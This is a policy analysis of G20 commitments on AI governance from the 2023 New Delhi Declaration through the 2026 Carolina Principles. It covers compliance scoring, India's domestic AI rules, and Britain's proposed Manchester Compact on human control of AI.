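The AI paragraph's main strength is the range of governments that accepted it. The United States, China, Russia and the European Union all agreed that AI safety and human oversight needed attention, and that talks on international governance should continue. G20 ministers had struggled that year to produce complete texts, and most of the ministerial documents annexed to the Declaration include a chair's summary. In the digital ministers' text, Russia rejected the passage on Ukraine, and China did not support including geopolitical issues. Every member supported the Declaration itself (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2023).

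*The G20 lives on, but mistrust between the West and China hampers* (2023), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that G20 declarations are useful, though often long and heavily caveated. They record what governments have agreed, which lets others hold them to account, and they signal new directions to companies and civil society. The Bennett School (2025), a public policy school at Cambridge, is more enthusiastic about the G20's work on AI. It sees the group's record over successive presidencies as a sustained effort to build an alternative to technological nationalism, but leaves open whether governments will carry it out.

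The German Marshall Fund was much less impressed. It judged that consensus on AI "proved elusive". The leaders recommitted to the 2019 principles and agreed to keep talking, but "refrained from making additional commitments".

Part of this dispute reflects different preferences in AI policy. In *New Delhi Declaration*, a column for Mint, Matthan praised the leaders for highlighting AI's benefits when other international forums had concentrated on its harms, and he approved of their pro-innovation approach. A reader worried about those harms would object to the same emphasis. Both could cite the text, which begins with prosperity and presents regulation as a way to maximise benefits.

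The German Marshall Fund's verdict is mostly right, but it understates the importance of the sentence on international governance. That sentence had no equivalent in earlier leaders' declarations, and Raina and Batra chose it as the AI commitment against which to assess each member's later conduct. It also matters that rival powers signed, though it would matter more if any of them had visibly made a concession. Supporting discussions did not require China to accept a rule or the United States to regulate a company. The members gained an agreed phrase, "international governance for AI", which any of them could cite when asking for the subject to go on the next agenda. Brazil, the next president, had already said that it would put AI there.

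## What governments did afterwards

The G20 Research Group judged that every member kept its New Delhi promise to promote international cooperation and further discussions on AI governance. In the group's final study of the New Delhi commitments, published in November 2024, Raina and Batra assessed what members did between 11 September 2023 and 10 October 2024. All 19 countries and the European Union received +1, the highest score, for an average of 100 per cent.

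### How the compliance score works

The group counted 290 commitments in the Declaration and assessed nine of them. For the AI commitment, the three possible scores had these meanings:

- +1: the member acted to promote international cooperation on AI and also to further discussions on its international governance.
- 0: the member promoted cooperation but not those discussions.
- −1: the member did neither.

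A government that helps to develop or assess international norms for AI meets both requirements for a full score, because Raina and Batra treat work on governance as a subset of cooperation. They also count "verbal reference affirmation" as action, and an effort does not have to be new. A minister who backed AI rules at an international meeting had therefore probably earned their government the +1. A government would score 0 if it cooperated with others on AI for 13 months without discussing rules for it.

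India's entry lists eleven actions. In November 2023 it joined 27 other countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, whose agenda was to identify the risks of frontier AI and build national policies around them. Modi gave his GPAI speech in December. Over the next few months India issued joint statements with France, the United Arab Emirates and Bhutan that touched on AI, and joined a group of countries supporting the G7's Hiroshima process. In May 2024 it signed the ministerial statement at the AI summit in Seoul. The other four actions are two UN General Assembly resolutions and two declarations by G20 ministers.

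None of the eleven items on the list is a law, a budget or a new institution. Modi's speech is included because calling for a global framework counts as furthering discussion of one, even if nobody takes up the idea. The UN resolutions are even weaker evidence. The General Assembly adopted both by consensus, so a country got credit for not objecting, and the same two resolutions appear in the entries for Russia and Saudi Arabia. Counting the G20 digital ministers' declaration of September 2024 is also somewhat circular. The ministers reaffirmed their commitment to international dialogue on AI, and the analysts took this as evidence that members were keeping the leaders' earlier commitment to the same thing.

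Russia came last of the 20 members overall, and AI was the only one of the nine commitments on which it scored +1. Its AI entry consists largely of President Vladimir Putin's speeches and directives, talks with China on military AI, a memorandum with Iran on AI ethics, and meetings of the BRICS group of emerging economies. Several of these explicitly concerned cooperation with "friendly countries". The entry does not include Bletchley or Seoul. The score is still defensible, because Russia talked to other governments about AI standards and the leaders had not specified which governments or what kind of standards.

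The rubric also gives the same score to members that did very different amounts of work. Helping to draft a treaty earns +1, and so does letting a UN resolution pass. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, adopted an AI treaty that is legally binding on the countries that join it. Raina and Batra list Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico and the United States among the governments that took part, alongside the EU and the Council's own members. India was not among them. The treaty talks had begun before the New Delhi summit, so the leaders' promise can't have caused them.

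The analysts sometimes applied their own terms loosely. In Mexico's entry, they credit the country with "strong action" on AI governance for its part in the treaty, then write in the next sentence that it took no strong action to further discussions on governance. They still gave Mexico +1, which was probably right, since the rubric doesn't require the action to be strong.

The group converts an average score S into a percentage with the formula 50 × (S + 1), so 100 per cent means that everyone complied fully, while partial compliance by everyone would give 50 per cent.

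| Commitment | Average for all members | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cooperation and governance talks | 100% | +1 | +1 |
| Access to climate funds | 98% | +1 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 95% | +1 | 0 |
| Action plan on the SDGs | 85% | +1 | 0 |
| Access to vaccines and other medical products | 83% | 0 | 0 |
| Economic effects of the war | 83% | 0 | 0 |
| Investment in farming and food | 78% | −1 | 0 |
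| World Bank finance for poorer countries | 73% | +1 | 0 |
| Gender pay gap | 70% | 0 | −1 |

The average across all nine was 85 per cent. According to Raina and Batra, India scored 72 per cent and came 18th, an awkward result for the country that had chaired the summit. The lower scores were mostly for promises that needed money or changes at home. One exception was the leaders' promise to address the economic effects of the war. It was about as vague as the one on AI, but seven members got only partial credit for it.

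The 100 per cent score is accurate, but it mostly reflects how little the leaders had promised. They had committed to promoting discussions, not to creating rules or institutions, so it was fair for the researchers to assess them only on discussions.

The leaders wrote that they would "work together", so the analysts could fairly have applied a somewhat harder test and asked whether members with rival interests had discussed the same proposal. The Bletchley summit would have met that test, since China and the United States both signed its declaration, but Russia's meetings with friendly countries would not have.

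There is no later score on AI governance to compare, because *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) assessed 13 of the next summit's 174 commitments and none was on that subject. The nearest was on the transparency of digital platforms. The results still show how quickly a member's conduct can change. The United States scored 94 per cent on the New Delhi commitments but 27 per cent on the Rio ones, the lowest of any member. Most of the Rio assessment period came after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025.

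### The proposed framework after 2023

GPAI was the first place where Modi's framework might have advanced, since its members had planned further work on guardrails. The main result when they met again in New Delhi in July 2024 was a merger of GPAI with the OECD's work on AI, in a partnership of 44 countries. The merger gave the group more members and a stronger institution behind it, but did not produce the protocols for testing frontier AI that Modi had asked for.

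India's junior technology minister had hoped for a global safety framework by about the time of the Seoul summit, but the document India signed there was more preliminary. According to Raina and Batra, the ministers agreed to produce reports on the evidence of AI risk and to identify risk thresholds, "with the goal of developing proposals for further discussion". This was a step towards rules on frontier AI and was more technical than anything in the Declaration.

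Under Brazil's presidency, the G20 moved towards narrower subjects. In July 2024 its labour ministers said they would establish guidelines on AI in the workplace, focused on preventing algorithmic discrimination and bias. Modi had raised both jobs and bias at the B20 the year before, so this was closer to his original concerns than most of what governments did after India's presidency. At the Rio summit that November, the leaders reaffirmed the 2019 principles, added UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, and recognised the UN's role in international cooperation on AI.

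The UN then did more than the G20 to make the discussions permanent. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on governing it, neither of which can make rules. The panel resembles the body that von der Leyen had suggested to G20 leaders in New Delhi.

Modi returned to the subject at the Johannesburg summit on 23 November 2025. According to the official text from PMIndia, he said that "we need a global compact on AI" that includes effective human oversight, safety by design, transparency, and strict prohibitions on using AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. He added that AI systems affecting human life, security or public trust must be auditable, and that people must keep final responsibility for decisions.

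This was more specific than anything he had told G20 leaders in 2023. The proposal to ban certain uses outright was new, and officials could turn a duty to make systems auditable into a rule. But he again named no institution, draft or date. As in New Delhi, he also spoke too late to influence the leaders' declaration, which they had adopted the day before. The United States, whose companies build many of the most capable systems, had boycotted the summit.

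In the same speech he asked the G20 to develop a global framework on "talent mobility", meaning easier movement of skilled workers between countries, but he did not assign the AI compact to the G20 or anyone else. He made similar appeals at other meetings, including the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's own AI Impact Summit a year later and the G7 summit in June 2026, where he called for global AI standards (IANS, *PM Modi urges global AI standards, child safety at G7 Summit*, 2026).

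### India's rules at home

India acted on some of Modi's concerns through its own law and guidance. On 1 March 2024, its information technology ministry advised platforms to get the government's permission before offering under-tested AI models to Indian users. This was the closest India came to the pre-deployment checks Modi had proposed at GPAI. A new advisory on 15 March dropped the permission requirement but kept warnings about unreliable models, labels for possible deepfakes and a duty not to permit bias, a concern he had mentioned at the B20. The India AI Governance Guidelines of November 2025 cover more risks, including bias and deepfakes, but they are voluntary, rely mainly on existing laws and advise against a separate AI law for now. The firmest measure came in February 2026, when the ministry amended its binding rules for online platforms to require clear labels on realistic synthetic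 audio, images and video. This responds directly to Modi's warnings about deepfakes and is close to the label he had asked Sam Altman about. India has no equivalent binding rule on testing frontier models.

### The Carolina principles

The United States, which took over the G20 presidency for 2026, opposed building AI governance through the G20. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, cited a Reuters report that Washington would use a ministerial meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang were due to attend, with Elon Musk joining by video. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

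The ministers adopted a statement on innovation and a separate set of principles, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The most important part for regulation covers the adoption of new technologies. Governments "aim to" apply each sector's existing rules first, such as those for medicines or banking, "where appropriate". They should write new rules only for problems that existing law can't handle, and should weigh the drawbacks of delaying a useful technology. Other principles cover research funding, public procurement and regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

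News reports made the outcome sound more restrictive than it was. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the principles as a call to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. The United States held that position before the meeting, but neither the principles nor the accompanying statement contains such a clause. The ministers did agree to limit new regulation, as the United States wanted. White House adviser Michael Kratsios had planned to ask countries to "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to GDN Online, and the ministers accepted almost the same phrase.

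The bigger change from 2023 is in the ministers' text on international governance. The table compares the Declaration with the principles and the G20's *Innovation Ministerial Statement* (2026).

| Subject | Leaders, New Delhi 2023 | Ministers, Chapel Hill 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The 2019 AI principles | Reaffirmed their commitment | "Acknowledge" them as previous work |
| International talks | Will work together to promote further discussions on governance | Members make their own policies, "while allowing for engagement in international discussions" |
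| Regulation | A pro-innovation approach that takes risks into account | Existing sector rules first, new ones for gaps |
| Human oversight and bias | Must be addressed | Not mentioned |

In 2023, G20 members promised to promote discussions on global AI rules. Three years later, their ministers only allowed for such discussions and gave priority to national sovereignty. The ministers' texts can't cancel a leaders' declaration, and they keep some of the older language, including "human-centric" and several references to privacy. But a government that wants to avoid talks on global AI rules can now cite a sentence from a G20 text.

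The principles leave more room for regulation than the American campaign for them might suggest. A frontier model can write software, give medical advice and help with research, so no single sector's regulator covers it. A government could reasonably call this a gap and write testing rules, as Modi proposed in December 2023, without breaking any commitment it made in North Carolina. But it would be acting alone, and Modi's argument was that countries should act together.

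Who agreed to all this is less certain than the announcements implied. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told reporters that "we had all 20 countries agree", according to IANS (2026), and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes him on a "historic moment of unity". The ministers used narrower wording, "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". China's embassy had not told reporters beforehand whether China would attend, and Trump had said in 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the Miami summit.

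Lutnick's count includes India. India's agreement to the text fits its domestic policy well, since its 2025 guidelines also start from existing law. The agreement is harder to reconcile with the global compact Modi had requested ten months earlier. Indian officials could reply that a country can sign a text on national policy and still ask for global rules, and the clause on international discussions allows for that. But if India had treated the compact as a priority, this text was an obvious place to ask for a sentence about it.

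The ministers went further on skills, another of Modi's concerns from 2023. In the G20's *AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026), they set out nine voluntary aims, including apprenticeships, retraining and student access to high-performance computers, but they set no targets and pledged no money.

### Miami and the Manchester Compact

As of early December 2026, G20 leaders have not responded to the Carolina principles. When they meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December, they can strengthen the September language, repeat it or leave it out. Stan expected other governments to spend the three months after Chapel Hill negotiating against the American position. Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a collection of leaders' essays published before the meeting, gives a small hint of who wants to discuss governance. Xi Jinping's essay has a title calling for "just, equitable" AI governance,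 and British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's also mentions AI. Modi's is called "A force for global progress".

Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Burnham wants to use it to secure an agreement called the Manchester Compact. He told a committee of MPs on 30 November that nations must rally behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026).

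Burnham's reasons differ from Modi's. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), a transcript published by the committee member Liam Byrne, Burnham reads from a letter he had just received from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models, that this appears to be speeding up development, and that nobody knows whether AI could eventually improve itself without human involvement. Modi's 2023 speeches were mostly about people who might miss out on AI or be deceived by it. The two leaders' remedies have more in common than their reasons, since both the Manchester plan and Modi's 2025 compact include human oversight.

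Burnham has an advantage over Modi because Britain has announced its plan before its G20 year begins, so officials can work on a draft through a whole cycle of meetings. Incident reporting is also a better starting point for negotiators than "responsible" AI, because they can argue about what counts as an incident and who has to be told.

The main obstacle is reaching consensus. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Trump rejected the idea of global AI rules when Burnham promoted it at the UN in September, even though their governments were building a partnership on AI defence at the time. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a Chatham House analysis, argues that Britain can use the presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but needs the support of both the United States and China. China has asked for international AI governance, though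 it may want something quite different from the British plan. The United States would have to accept independent checks and incident reporting a year after persuading the G20's ministers to put national policy first.
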